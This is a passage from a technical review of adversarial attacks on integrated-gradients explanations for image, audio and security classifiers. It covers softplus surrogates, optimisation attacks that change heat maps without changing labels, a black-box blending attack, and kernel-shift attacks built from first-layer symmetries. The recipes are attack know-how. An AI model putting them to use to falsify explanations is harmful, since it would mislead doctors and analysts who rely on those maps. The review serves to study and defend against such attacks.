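Using more steps doesn't help. With x₁ fixed at 1, the 100-step sum is piecewise constant in x₂. It jumps by 0.01 just above x₂ = 1, when another path point passes the kink, and again near 1.041 and 1.083. Its average slope is about 0.25, but it is flat between jumps, so automatic differentiation returns zero there. With 1,000 steps, the flat sections are shorter but still flat. *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls* (Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues, 2023) describes the general problem that more sample points make a numerical integral more accurate without improving its computed derivative.

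Computer graphics has the same difficulty. The brightness of a surface is an integral over all the directions from which light arrives, and it changes when an object moves in front of a lamp. Zeng, Cai and Zhao (2025) explain in *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering* that differentiating the light on either side of the object's edge misses the effect of the moving edge. Rendering programs therefore add a separate boundary term, which requires finding the edges first. For IG, this would mean finding every kink the path crosses and computing how fast each one moves.

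On the two-feature network, the error may do little harm. The missing amounts are proportional to the attributions, so they cancel if the attacker rescales the attributions to sum to 1. The same is true of any model with a single unit and a score of zero at the baseline. With a second route to the output, the error can hide a useful attack. Let

F = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.49x₃

At (1, 1, 1) the attributions are (0.5, 0.5, 0.49). Lowering x₂ to 0.9 changes them to about (0.474, 0.426, 0.49), which makes x₃ the most important feature. Yet automatic differentiation gives the attributions of x₁ and x₃ a zero derivative with respect to x₂, so an attacker using these derivatives to move x₃ above x₁ would not change x₂.

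As Sarpong and Commey note, the prediction of a ReLU network is piecewise linear and its plain gradient is piecewise constant. On the two-feature network, the gradient is (1, 1) wherever x₁ + x₂ is above 1, so the gradient's true derivative at (1, 1) is zero, and automatic differentiation computes it correctly. The attacker still can't use this derivative, because a zero doesn't show where the gradient's nearest jump is. Ghorbani and colleagues state that the gradient needed for the attack is 0 in ReLU networks, which holds exactly for the plain gradient. For IG, only the second term vanishes, so an unmodified attack may still change the input, but in the wrong direction.

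*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) avoids the zero by explaining the logarithm of a class's probability instead of its raw score. The conversion from scores to probabilities is curved, so the second derivatives are not zero even in a ReLU network. But for IG, these derivatives still leave out the movement of the kinks. Suppose the "dog" score is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and the "wolf" score is always 0. If we explain the log-probability of "dog" at (1, 1), the derivative of x₁'s attribution with respect to x₂ is 0.039, but automatic differentiation gives −0.086, which has the wrong sign.

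### The softplus surrogate

The usual repair is to compute the attack's direction on a smoothed copy of the network. The attacker keeps the weights and replaces each ReLU with

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βz))

This function follows ReLU closely except near 0, where it bends gradually. A larger β makes the bend sharper. The gap between the two functions is largest at z = 0, where it is (ln 2)/β, or about 0.07 for β = 10.

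Replacing ReLU with softplus works because it spreads out the second derivative. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes ReLU's second derivative as a spike at the kink. The spike is infinitely narrow but has an area of 1, so it contributes to the exact integral, but a program that samples separate points misses it. Softplus spreads the same area over a bump of height β/4, which is wide enough for points on the path to fall within it.

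The attacker uses the copy only to choose each step. Dombrowski and colleagues test the finished image on the original ReLU network, and Myana and colleagues compute all their reported results on the original, so any success is against the real model.

The choice of β matters. The table shows the derivative of IG₁ with respect to x₂ for the two-feature network, calculated at two nearby inputs with 100 path steps.

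| Function | At (1, 1) | At (1, 1.02) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, exact derivative | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| ReLU, automatic differentiation | 0 | 0 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.117 | 0.116 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.250 | 0.245 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.251 | 0.245 |
| Softplus, β = 1,000 | 1.250 | 0.0004 |

With β = 1, the surrogate differs too much from the original. With β = 1,000, the bump is narrower than the gap between path points. At (1, 1), one point lands on the bump's peak and the result is five times too large, while at (1, 1.02), no point lands on the bump. A sharper surrogate therefore needs more path steps. For a one-layer softplus network, Janizek and colleagues proved that the number of steps sufficient for a closely related integral grows with β².

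Dombrowski and colleagues raised β from 10 to 100 during each attack, which gave slightly better results than a fixed value. For DenseNet-121, they raised it from 30 to 300, because at lower values the smoothed copy's heat map did not resemble the original's. Smoothing can also reduce a network's accuracy. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a trained image classifier as a possible defence, its accuracy on ten classes fell from 77% to 10%, no better than chance. An attacker who smoothed that much would be following the gradients of a network that could no longer classify images.

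*H-Sets* (2026), a method for finding groups of interacting pixels, uses a smooth approximation of ReLU other than softplus because it gave less noisy explanations. *SmoothHess* (2023) measures interactions in a ReLU network without modifying the network. Many transformers need no surrogate because they already use GELU, a smooth activation function. Attacks on these models still require second derivatives, which automatic differentiation can compute.

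### Why the attacker has less influence near the baseline

The factor t in the derivative limits how far an attacker can move each path point by changing the input. A change of 0.1 in a feature moves the path point at t = 0.9 by 0.09, the point at t = 0.1 by 0.01, and the baseline not at all.

Changing the network to ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − b) moves the kink. At (1, 1), the path crosses the kink at t = b/2, and the derivative of IG₁ with respect to x₂ is b/4. The derivative is 0.45 when b = 1.8 and the crossing is at t = 0.9, but 0.05 when b = 0.2 and the crossing is at t = 0.1.

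For a smooth network, the same factor leads to a bound on any attack. Let M be the largest absolute value of any partial derivative of F, and let K be a constant such that the gradient never changes by more than K times the distance moved. Write Aᵢ(x) for the average gradient with respect to feature i along the path to x. After a perturbation δ, the change in the attribution is

IGᵢ(x + δ) − IGᵢ(x) = δᵢ · Aᵢ(x + δ) + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (Aᵢ(x + δ) − Aᵢ(x))

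The first part is at most M‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. For the second, the path point at t moves by tδ, so the gradient there changes by at most K · t · ‖δ‖. Averaging t over the path gives ½, and therefore

|IGᵢ(x + δ) − IGᵢ(x)| ≤ (M + ½ · K · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|) · ‖δ‖

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) proves a bound of this form. The half of the path nearer the baseline contributes only a quarter of the K term, because t is small there. Gradient × input is a simpler method that multiplies each feature by the gradient at the input. For this method, the same argument with a black baseline gives K instead of ½K.

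The bound is only useful if K is small. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that the second derivatives of a softplus network are bounded by a constant times β, so the guarantee weakens as the surrogate gets closer to ReLU. ReLU may have no bound, as the jump on max(x₁, x₂) showed. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* gives a similar example, F = |x₁ − x₂|. In both, the attribution jumps because the whole path switches from one side of a crease to the other. On ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the path crosses the crease at a single point, so the attribution near (1, 1) changes smoothly.

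### What the attack costs

Ghorbani and colleagues used 100 path steps and 300 attack iterations. Each iteration computes an attribution, which takes 100 gradients of the network, so the attack takes 30,000 gradients, compared with 300 for a classifier attack of the same length.

The software must then differentiate those gradients again. In Mehrpanah and colleagues' experiments, training a network with second-order terms took about four times as long as ordinary training. If a similar factor applies here, the attack requires as much computation as 120,000 ordinary gradients, or 400 times as much as the classifier attack. At 5 milliseconds per gradient, that is ten minutes for one image instead of 1.5 seconds. This is a rough estimate, and processing several path points in parallel would reduce the time.

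Computing every ∂IGᵢ/∂xⱼ separately would be impractical, because a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values and therefore about 22.7 billion derivatives. The attack needs only their weighted sum over i, which automatic differentiation can compute with one extra backward pass per path point. Estimating the derivatives by changing one value at a time and recomputing the attribution would avoid second derivatives, but each attack step would then require about 15 million gradient computations.

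Attackers can reduce the computation by using fewer path steps. To attack integrated gradients (IG), Dombrowski and colleagues used 30 path steps and 500 iterations, or 15,000 gradients, not counting the second differentiation. Their attack on the plain gradient used 1,500 iterations with one gradient each.

Some path methods do not suit this kind of attack. Guided IG builds its path step by step, favouring features with small gradients. A tiny change in the input can abruptly change which features it favours, so Myana and colleagues considered a gradient-based attack on it ill-posed. They also left out Blur IG, whose path consists of blurred copies of the input, because attacking it would have taken too much computation. An attack that exploits a network's symmetries avoids this computation because it needs no optimisation.

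### Classifier attacks that use integrated gradients

A separate line of research uses IG to attack classifiers. Examples include *Transferable Adversarial Attack based on Integrated Gradients* (2022) and *Improving Integrated Gradient-based Transferable Adversarial Examples by Refining the Integration Path*, by Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2024). In both, the attacker wants to change the label given by a model they can't inspect, so they design the perturbation on their own model and hope that it also fools the target.

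These attacks use the IG attribution, instead of the gradient at the current input, to choose the direction of each step. Averaging gradients along a path makes the direction steadier, which Ren and colleagues say makes the perturbation more likely to work on other models. The attacks never differentiate the attribution, so they need no second derivatives or softplus copy.

Ren and colleagues explain that such an attack depends mainly on the signs of the attributions, whereas an explanation also depends on their sizes. IG multiplies the average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the sign flips when the baseline value is higher than the input value, and the attack pushes that pixel the wrong way. A black baseline avoids this because no pixel can be darker than black. An earlier attack that used a black baseline, with perturbations designed on a ResNet-18 model, fooled the other models and defences in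 50.8% of cases on average. Using several arbitrary baselines reduced this to 13.6%, while Ren and colleagues' final method reached 73.9%. All three figures count wrong labels, so they don't measure how easily someone could alter an IG heat map.

Zhu and colleagues use classifier attacks to produce explanations. Their method follows an attack from the original input to an adversarial example and adds up the gradients along that path, which removes the need to pick a baseline by hand.

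## How well do adapted optimisation attacks work on integrated gradients?

Optimisation attacks change IG heat maps without changing the label, on both old and recent networks. It is harder to tell how much of that change random noise would have caused anyway, and this has been a problem since the earliest experiments. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked plain gradients, IG and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the network and the explanation method.

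### Three objectives

Top-k intersection can measure an attack's success, but it changes only when a pixel enters or leaves the top k, so it can't guide the attack. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore used three smoother versions of D. All three use the rescaled attributions, which are positive and sum to 1.

The top-k attack minimises the combined share of attribution held by the k pixels that were most important at the start. The mass-centre attack moves the average pixel position, weighted by attribution, as far as possible from its original place. The targeted attack maximises the share of attribution in a region of the image chosen by the attacker.

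The table shows how these differ for an image that is a single row of five pixels. It gives the original heat map and two maps that an attack might produce.

| Heat map | Shares of pixels 1 to 5 | Share of original top 2 | Centre of mass | Share of pixels 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10, 0.30, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.70 | 2.75 | 0.20 |
| Scattered | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.80 | 0.40 |
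| Displaced | 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35 | 0.35 | 3.70 | 0.60 |

A top-k attack would select the scattered map because it takes the most credit from pixels 2 and 3, although its centre has hardly moved. A mass-centre attack or a targeted attack on pixels 4 and 5 would select the displaced map, which is more likely to make a doctor look in the wrong place.

All three attacks use the loop of signed, clipped steps described earlier, with the label check at the end. Each of the 300 steps moves every pixel value by 0.5. With ε = 8, a pixel can reach its limit in 16 steps, so an attack can use most of its steps to reverse earlier moves and try other combinations.

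### The first results for IG

Ghorbani and colleagues ran the attacks on 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. They repeated the attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images, using their own network, which was 73% accurate. For IG on ImageNet, they used an image of uniform average colour as the baseline.

Across the tested range of ε, the top-k and mass-centre attacks damaged the heat maps far more than random noise of the same size. The two attacks scored about equally on top-1000 intersection and rank correlation. IG was the hardest of the three methods to attack, both on these measures and on the shift in the centre of mass. The same ordering held on CIFAR-10. The targeted attack is shown only in individual examples, because each image needs its own target region. In one example, with ε = 8, the attack moved the heat map for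 a lorry to the cloud above it for all three methods.

At ε = 8, randomly raising or lowering each pixel's value kept less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in the top 1,000 on average, for IG as well as for the other two methods. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a random ranking would keep 2%. Noise alone therefore caused most of the damage that this measure can record, so an attack could not lower the overlap much further.

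The heat map's centre of mass is a better measure for distinguishing attacks from noise. Ghorbani and colleagues observed that noise disturbed local patches of the map but kept its overall shape, while the mass-centre attack visibly moved it. Of their measures, the shift in the centre also agreed best with how different the maps looked to a person.

### Does the number of pixels explain it?

Ghorbani and colleagues attributed the fragility partly to the number of input features. In a network with a single unit, the score is g(w · x) for some curved function g. If the attacker moves each feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's input rises by ε · Σ|wᵢ|. When the n weights are equal in size and the weight vector has a Euclidean length of 1, Σ|wᵢ| equals √n. This is about 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour photograph,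 so the same ε changes the unit's input about seven times as much for the photograph.

CIFAR-10 heat maps were harder to disturb than ImageNet ones, although the two experiments also used different networks. But the single-unit example can't explain a change in a heat map's pattern. The unit's gradient is g′(w · x) · w, so an attack multiplies every feature's attribution by the same factor, and the map looks identical after rescaling. To change the pattern, an attacker needs at least two units and a perturbation that affects them differently. The argument about dimension then applies to how much the attacker can change each unit's input.

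The researchers blamed the network rather than the maps, because its sensitivities differ so much between two nearly identical images. A plain-gradient map correctly gives those sensitivities at the original image, and the new map correctly gives them at the altered one. The distinction matters for anyone trying to fix the problem, but it doesn't help a doctor who reads the map as information about the tissue.

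### Copying a chosen heat map

In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues set a harder goal: making the heat map of one image look like that of another. Let T be the target map and let G(x) be the list of the network's outputs for all classes. The attack uses gradient descent to solve

minimise ‖I(x + δ) − T‖² + γ · ‖G(x + δ) − G(x)‖²

The first term moves the explanation towards the target. The second penalises any change in the outputs, and γ sets its weight. Because G covers every class, keeping the "dog" score steady doesn't satisfy the second term if the "wolf" score changes. After each step, the program resets any pixel value that has left the valid range.

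The researchers attacked six explanation methods, including IG, with full access to the network. For each method, they used VGG-16, a large convolutional network from 2014, and 100 random pairs of ImageNet images. One image in each pair supplied the target map, and the attack altered the other. For IG, they used a baseline of zeros and checked that 30 path steps were enough for the attributions to add up approximately to the score.

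Every altered image kept its label, and the median change in the network's output vector was around 0.001 for all six methods. The new heat maps closely resembled their targets. In one example, the attack gave a picture of a dog the heat map of a cat, and the result for IG looked as good as those for the other methods.

This result may be compatible with the earlier finding that IG is hard to attack, because the two experiments fixed different things. Ghorbani and colleagues fixed ε and measured how much the map could change. Dombrowski and colleagues fixed a target map, left ε out of their formula, and checked afterwards that the altered images still looked like the originals. Attacking IG may take a larger perturbation than attacking other methods, but one that is still not obvious.

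Dombrowski and colleagues tested the attack on integrated gradients with only 100 images and one network. They extended it to ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, but those tests used plain gradients, and their CIFAR-10 test used layer-wise relevance propagation.

Later summaries have sometimes overstated these two papers' results. Sarpong and Commey say the papers show that a small perturbation can change the attribution by an arbitrarily large amount, and list Grad-CAM among the methods attacked. Neither paper attacked Grad-CAM, and the plain gradient of a fixed ReLU network cannot change by an arbitrarily large amount because it takes only finitely many values.

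### The curvature theorem

Dombrowski and colleagues also asked why such small perturbations are enough. Their answer is easiest to picture with two features, x₁ and x₂, as map coordinates and the score as ground height. Inputs with equal scores form contour lines, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to the contour and points in the steepest uphill direction.

An attacker who keeps the model's score fixed has to move the input along a contour of equal score. The gradient's direction, which determines how credit is divided between the features, changes only where that contour curves.

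Curvature measures how fast the uphill direction turns along a contour. A step of length 1 along a circular contour with a radius of 100 turns it by 0.01 radians, or about half a degree. On a circle with a radius of 0.5, the same step turns it by 2 radians, or 115 degrees. With thousands of features, the contours become surfaces that can bend more sharply in some directions than in others, and the attacker benefits most from the sharpest bend.

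The theorem makes this precise for a softplus network. Let n(x) be the gradient at x rescaled to length 1, and let p and q be two nearby inputs with the same score. Then

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ κ · d(p, q) ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

Here κ is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood, and d(p, q) is the length of the shortest route from p to q that stays on the surface of equal score. C depends on the network's weights, and β is the sharpness of the softplus. The theorem also requires that the gradient doesn't shrink to zero nearby.

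The distance d(p, q) along the surface can be much longer than the straight line between the two inputs, just as two points on opposite sides of a ravine can be close together but a long walk apart. Two images that look alike may therefore be far apart along the surface, which allows their heat maps to differ widely.

The function max(x₁, x₂) shows the effect of β. It equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its contours have a right-angled corner where x₁ = x₂. Replacing ReLU with softplus rounds off the corner, giving it a curvature of β/√2 at its middle. The table gives x₁'s share of the credit at the input (1, 0.99), with the baseline at (0, 0) for IG. At (0.99, 1), which has the same score, the shares of x₁ and x₂ are swapped.

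| Version | Plain gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 10 | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| Softplus, β = 1,000 | 100.0% | 93.1% |
| ReLU | 100% | 100% |

With β = 100, an attacker who moves the input from (1, 0.99) to (0.99, 1) shifts 46 percentage points of credit from x₁ to x₂ in the plain gradient, but only 24 in IG. The shift is smaller in IG because the path approaches the line x₁ = x₂ as it nears the baseline, and the smoothed function divides credit almost equally near that line. This can make IG harder to attack. The advantage disappears with ReLU, because the whole path then crosses the line at once.

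The theorem covers only the rescaled gradient, so it gives no bound for IG. Because it sets an upper limit, a large β · C doesn't prove that an attack exists. The limit may also be very loose, since C grows with products of the layers' weight norms. If each of 16 layers had a norm of 10, the product would be 10¹⁶. The theorem is more useful for suggesting that explanations computed on a smoother network are harder to manipulate, which is the basis of one family of defences.

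Curvature also depends on training. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved that training with a larger learning rate, which adjusts the weights in bigger steps, tends to reduce a related quantity, the strongest curvature of the network's output as the input changes. The proof relies on idealised assumptions about training. Two networks with the same architecture may therefore differ in how easily an attacker can alter their heat maps. The result applies to gradient-based attributions but often fails for explanations based on the attention weights of transformers, which the same training can make less stable.

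### IG on current networks

SqueezeNet and VGG-16 are now old, and newer architectures might be less vulnerable. In 2026, Myana and colleagues attacked IG on six ImageNet networks, three of them transformers (ViT-Base, EVA-02 and DeiT3). Their attacker also had full access to the model. For each image, they ran 100 steps from each of three random starting points, kept every feature within 0.1 of its original value, and minimised the cosine similarity between the old and new attributions. Scaling all the attributions by the same positive factor doesn't change their cosine similarity, so the attack had to change their pattern.

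They had separately measured the effect of 50 random perturbations within the same limit. In the table, "change" is the Euclidean distance between the old and new attributions under the worst perturbation found for each image. "Relative change" is the percentage change in the attribution divided by the percentage change in the image.

| Network | Change: noise | Change: attack | Relative change: noise | Relative change: attack |
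|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.69 | 2.04 | 30 | 117 |
| EfficientNet | 0.35 | 1.27 | 19 | 65 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.90 | 1.76 | 23 | 41 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 1.29 | 21 | 52 |
| EVA-02 | 0.66 | 1.17 | 134 | 66 |
| DeiT3 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 42 | 78 |

The attack moved the attributions 1.8 to 3.7 times as far as the worst random perturbation did. On ResNet101, the relative change was 117, which means that altering the image by 1% changed the attribution by more than its own size. The newer transformer architectures were not consistently more robust than the convolutional networks.

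EVA-02 is an exception on the relative measure, where noise scored twice as high as the attack, possibly because the attack didn't optimise that measure. Since noise scored higher, the attack did not find the worst case, and the other figures in the table may be underestimates too.

Myana and colleagues also attacked IDGI, another path method, which divides each step's gain in score among the features according to their squared gradients. The relative changes in its attributions were 40 to 78, and on three of the six networks they were higher than for IG. The absolute changes were only 0.009 to 0.037, depending on the network, compared with at least 1.17 for IG. But IDGI's attributions are much smaller numbers, so a measure of absolute change makes them look stable.

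These results don't show where on the image the attribution moved. None of the attack measures is a top-k intersection or a shift in the centre of mass, so the results can't be compared directly with the SqueezeNet figures or show whether a person would notice the change.

### Audio deepfake detectors

Three further studies from 2026 examine how attacks affect explanations, but none tested a path method. In one of them, *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) attacked two explanation methods, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, on three detectors of synthetic music and 100 recordings. They computed the attacks from the models' gradients, which requires full access to the models.

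For sound, ε is a poor guide to what people notice, because a loud tone can hide a quieter one at a similar frequency that would be obvious in silence. The researchers therefore computed a masking threshold for each recording, which estimates how loud an added sound can be at each frequency before a listener hears it. Their loss function penalises cosine similarity between the old and new heat maps, any part of the perturbation that is louder than the threshold, and any change of label.

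This made the attacks much less audible. On AST, a transformer for audio, the altered recordings scored 4.06 on PESQ, a standard measure of sound quality with a maximum of 4.5, compared with 2.77 for a standard attack that ignored audibility. Dense recordings such as rock and electronic music were easier to attack than classical or acoustic pieces, probably because they have more places to hide a perturbation.

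It is less clear how far the heat maps moved. Kitłowski and colleagues scored each attack by multiplying the change in the map by the sound quality, gave a score of zero if the label changed, and reported average ranks. These ranks show which detector was easiest to attack, but not whether its heat map changed a little or a lot. They also reported no comparison with random noise.

They concluded that attention-based detectors are especially easy to steer. AST was the most vulnerable of the three detectors, with a mean rank of 3.0, but SpecTTTra, the most resistant at 7.8, also uses attention. Three detectors are too few to separate the effect of attention from that of their other differences.

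### Security classifiers

The other two studies are about software that flags phishing links and hostile network traffic. Analysts use explanations to decide which of these alerts to pursue. In *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) trained small neural networks for both tasks and attacked them with full access to their gradients. They explained the predictions with SHAP, which estimates a feature's contribution from how the output changes when that feature is added to different combinations of the others.

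These attacks targeted the prediction, and the researchers measured afterwards how much the explanation had changed. In the strongest test on phishing links, accuracy fell from 91% to 30%, so most of the labels had changed, and we would expect their explanations to change too. The study therefore doesn't show that an attacker can change the explanation while keeping the label. It does show that the features with the largest gradients also tend to have the least stable SHAP values.

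Their follow-up, Rajhans and Khawarey's *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), comes closer to that. It covers random forests and XGBoost, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. The output of such a model is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and IG can't explain it. For the same reason, the attacks on these models used only their outputs.

One of these attacks, ZOO, estimates gradients by changing each feature slightly and measuring the effect on the output. It barely reduced XGBoost's accuracy on phishing links, which averaged 98.0% under attack and 98.1% without it. The SHAP values still shifted, and the researchers concluded that an attack too weak to change the label can mislead an analyst.

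The researchers' main measure, the Explainability Stability Index, doesn't show how far a perturbation moves an explanation. It compares the average shift in SHAP values at each ε with the shift at the largest ε tested. The index is 0.5 if the shift grows steadily with ε, and close to 0 if the shift reaches its full size immediately, whether that size is large or negligible. XGBoost scored 0.056 on one dataset of encrypted traffic, which is the lowest score possible with the researchers' ten values of ε if the shift never decreases. The smallest perturbation therefore moved the explanation about as much as the largest.

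The follow-up also shows that a badly tuned attack can make a model look more robust than it is. In the first study, an attack with ten small steps did less damage than a single large one, which is the opposite of what people expect. Each step was 0.01, so the attack could move a feature by at most 0.1 even when ε was 0.3. Increasing the step size to 0.05 lowered average accuracy on network traffic from 76% to 68%, below the 71% under the single-step attack. Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that IG was hardest to attack likewise depends on both IG and the attack they used.

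### An attack without the model's weights

All the IG results so far assume that the attacker has access to the network itself. *eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) tested IG against an attacker who sees only predictions and explanations. The attack uses no gradients or repeated steps.

Suppose the image shows a dog and the network's second choice is "cat". The attacker finds a picture that the network classifies as a cat with very high confidence and requests its heat map. They select the pixel values that count most strongly in favour of "cat" and blend them faintly into the dog image at the same positions:

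new value = (1 − α) · dog value + α · cat value

With α = 0.03, no value can change by more than 3% of the full range, or 7.65 on a scale from 0 to 255. That is within the limit of ε = 8 that Ghorbani and colleagues used.

Pesce and colleagues compared the attack with Gaussian noise on ResNet-18 and on ViT-B16, a transformer. The table shows the results for IG with α = 0.03. Each figure is the sum of the absolute changes in the attributions as a percentage of the original map's total.

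| Share of the cat image's positive features blended in | ResNet-18: attack | ResNet-18: noise | ViT-B16: attack | ViT-B16: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.0 | 17.5 | 12.3 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 40.7 | 38.7 | 37.9 | 13.1 |
| 20% | 52.1 | 45.6 | 49.1 | 17.8 |
| 80% | 71.6 | 57.8 | 69.5 | 28.5 |

On ResNet-18, the attack did worse than noise when it blended in 1% of the features, and only slightly better at 10%. On the transformer, it changed the heat map two to three times as much as noise did. This gap was larger because noise affected the transformer much less. At this strength, the attack itself changed the two networks' heat maps by nearly the same amount. The researchers took the larger gap to mean that transformers are more vulnerable, and at higher values of α the attack did usually change the transformer's maps more.

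Some of the attack's advantage over noise may come from making a larger change to the image. The blended images differed slightly more from the originals than the noisy ones did, and they changed the network's confidence more. With 10% of the features on ViT-B16, confidence in the original label changed by 1.1 percentage points under the attack and 0.2 under noise.

This attack is weaker than one with full access, but it is easy to run and needs little information. The service must return a heat map for a picture the attacker submits. A public service that attaches an explanation to every prediction would do this, but a hospital that shows explanations only to its own staff would not do it for an outsider.

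## Can an attack be built from a network's symmetries, without optimisation?

It can, if the network's first layer discards some of the information in the input. An attacker can then add a pattern that this layer cancels exactly, which changes IG's attributions but leaves every output the same. Simpson, Costanza and colleagues introduced this attack in a purely theoretical paper, *Algebraic Adversarial Attacks on Integrated Gradients* (2024). They extended it to other explanation methods and added experiments in *Algebraic Adversarial Attacks on Explainability Models* (2025).

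Simpson and colleagues object to optimisation because "one cannot trace how an adversarial point was generated". Even with a log of all 300 steps of an attack, a reader couldn't tell why the final image keeps its label while its heat map changes. They wanted a formula that produces the altered input and guarantees that the output stays the same.

In the 2025 paper, an altered input x̃ counts as an attack if it meets three conditions:

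1. No feature changes by more than ε.
2. F(x̃) = F(x), where F is the full list of the network's outputs.
3. The attribution at x̃ differs from the attribution at x.

The second condition is stricter than keeping the label or a single score. The third is very weak, because a change from 0.5 to 0.5001 would satisfy it.

An attack is algebraic if x̃ = g·x for some transformation g in a group. A group is a set of transformations in which any two combine to give another member and each one can be undone. The group is a symmetry group of the network if none of its transformations ever changes the network's output. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) gives the example of a network that detects an abnormal heartbeat wherever it occurs in a recording. Shifting the recording in time is a symmetry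 that engineers might build in on purpose. Simpson and colleagues look for unintended symmetries that follow from the first layer's weights.

### Patterns that the first layer cancels

Most networks begin by computing weighted sums of the input features. We can write such a network as F(x) = f(Wx + b), where the matrix W has one row of weights for each first-layer neuron, b is a list of constants and f is the rest of the network.

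The kernel of W is the set of all vectors u for which Wu = 0. If u is in the kernel, then W(x + u) + b = Wx + b, so the rest of the network receives the same numbers. Adding such a vector to the input is called a kernel shift. Kernel shifts form a group, because the sum of two kernel vectors is also in the kernel and subtracting u undoes adding u.

For F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), W is the single row (1, 1), and its kernel consists of all vectors of the form (s, −s). Adding u = (0.2, −0.2) to the input (1, 1) gives (1.2, 0.8). The features still sum to 2 and the score is still 1, but with baseline (0, 0) the IG attribution changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4).

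The size of the kernel depends on the rank of W, which is the number of rows left after removing any that are combinations of the others. For example, three neurons with weights (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1) give a rank of 2, because the third row is the sum of the first two. Each independent row imposes one condition on u, so with n features the kernel has n − rank dimensions. Here that is 3 − 2 = 1, and the kernel consists of the multiples of (1, −1, 1). A layer with fewer neurons than features always has a kernel with at least one dimension.

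The attacker first computes the kernel by standard linear algebra, which requires only the weights of the first layer and needs to be done only once per network. They then pick a vector from the kernel, scale it so that its largest entry is ε, and add it to the input. If a company adapts a public model and leaves the first layer unchanged, the attacker can use the public weights.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues had come close to this attack in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). They added the same pattern m to every image of a handwritten digit and adjusted the constants b so that the new network gave the same outputs on the shifted images as the old one gave on the originals. When m was a pattern of checkered boxes, the boxes appeared in the IG heat maps with both baselines tested. A kernel shift is the special case in which b needs no adjustment, so the attacker does not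 have to change the network. Kindermans and colleagues' network had 1,024 first-layer neurons for 784 pixels, so it was not guaranteed to have a kernel.

### Rotating the input

The second construction multiplies the input x by a matrix g for which Wg = W, so the first layer gives the same result for gx as for x. For IG, Simpson and colleagues mainly use rotations and reflections with this property.

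A rotation needs a kernel of at least two dimensions, so the smallest example has three features. Let F = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1), with baseline (0, 0, 0). Rotating the input by 120° about the direction (1, 1, 1) shifts each value one place, taking (1.2, 0.8, 1) to (1, 1.2, 0.8). The sum stays at 3 and the score at 2, but the attribution changes from (0.80, 0.53, 0.67) to (0.67, 0.80, 0.53).

For any single input, though, this is another kernel shift. Since Wg = W, we have W(gx − x) = 0, so the new input differs from the old one by a vector in the kernel. In the example this vector is (−0.2, 0.4, −0.2), which sums to zero. The two constructions differ only when an attacker applies the same transformation to many inputs. A shift adds the same pattern to all of them, whereas a rotation changes each one differently and leaves some, such as (1, 1, 1), unchanged.

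The example also contradicts the claim by Simpson and colleagues in the 2024 paper that the rotation attack fails when the baseline is zero, because rotating zero gives zero. The example's baseline is zero, yet the attribution changes. In their formula, the rotation also changes the direction along which IG measures credit, even when the baseline doesn't move.

The 2025 paper has a different problem in its recipe for computing rotations. The recipe rotates the plane containing two vectors, and Simpson and colleagues take one from the kernel and use the input itself as the other. On ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with input (1, 1) and ε = 0.2, the recipe produces (0.80, 1.16), which lowers the score from 1 to 0.967 and so breaks the second condition. Taking both vectors from the kernel fixes the problem.

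### Experiments on three small networks

Simpson and colleagues tested the attack on three two-layer networks. Each kernel dimension in the table is the number of features minus the number of first-layer neurons, which assumes no row of weights is redundant.

| Data | Features | First-layer neurons | Kernel dimensions | Test accuracy | ε or size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 16 | 768 | 96.1% | ε = 1 |
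| Wisconsin breast cancer | 30 | 16 | 14 | 96.8% | none given |
| Mobile network traffic | 20 | 8 | 12 | 97.3% | largest change 1 |

The second network classifies breast masses as malignant or benign from measurements of sampled cells. The third uses traffic recorded from five mobile devices to predict whether a device runs Android or iOS.

The researchers altered an MNIST image of a 5. They combined kernel vectors, using the pixel values of another digit as weights, so that the resulting pattern roughly resembled a 3. As they made the pattern stronger, both the IG heat map and the image changed more.

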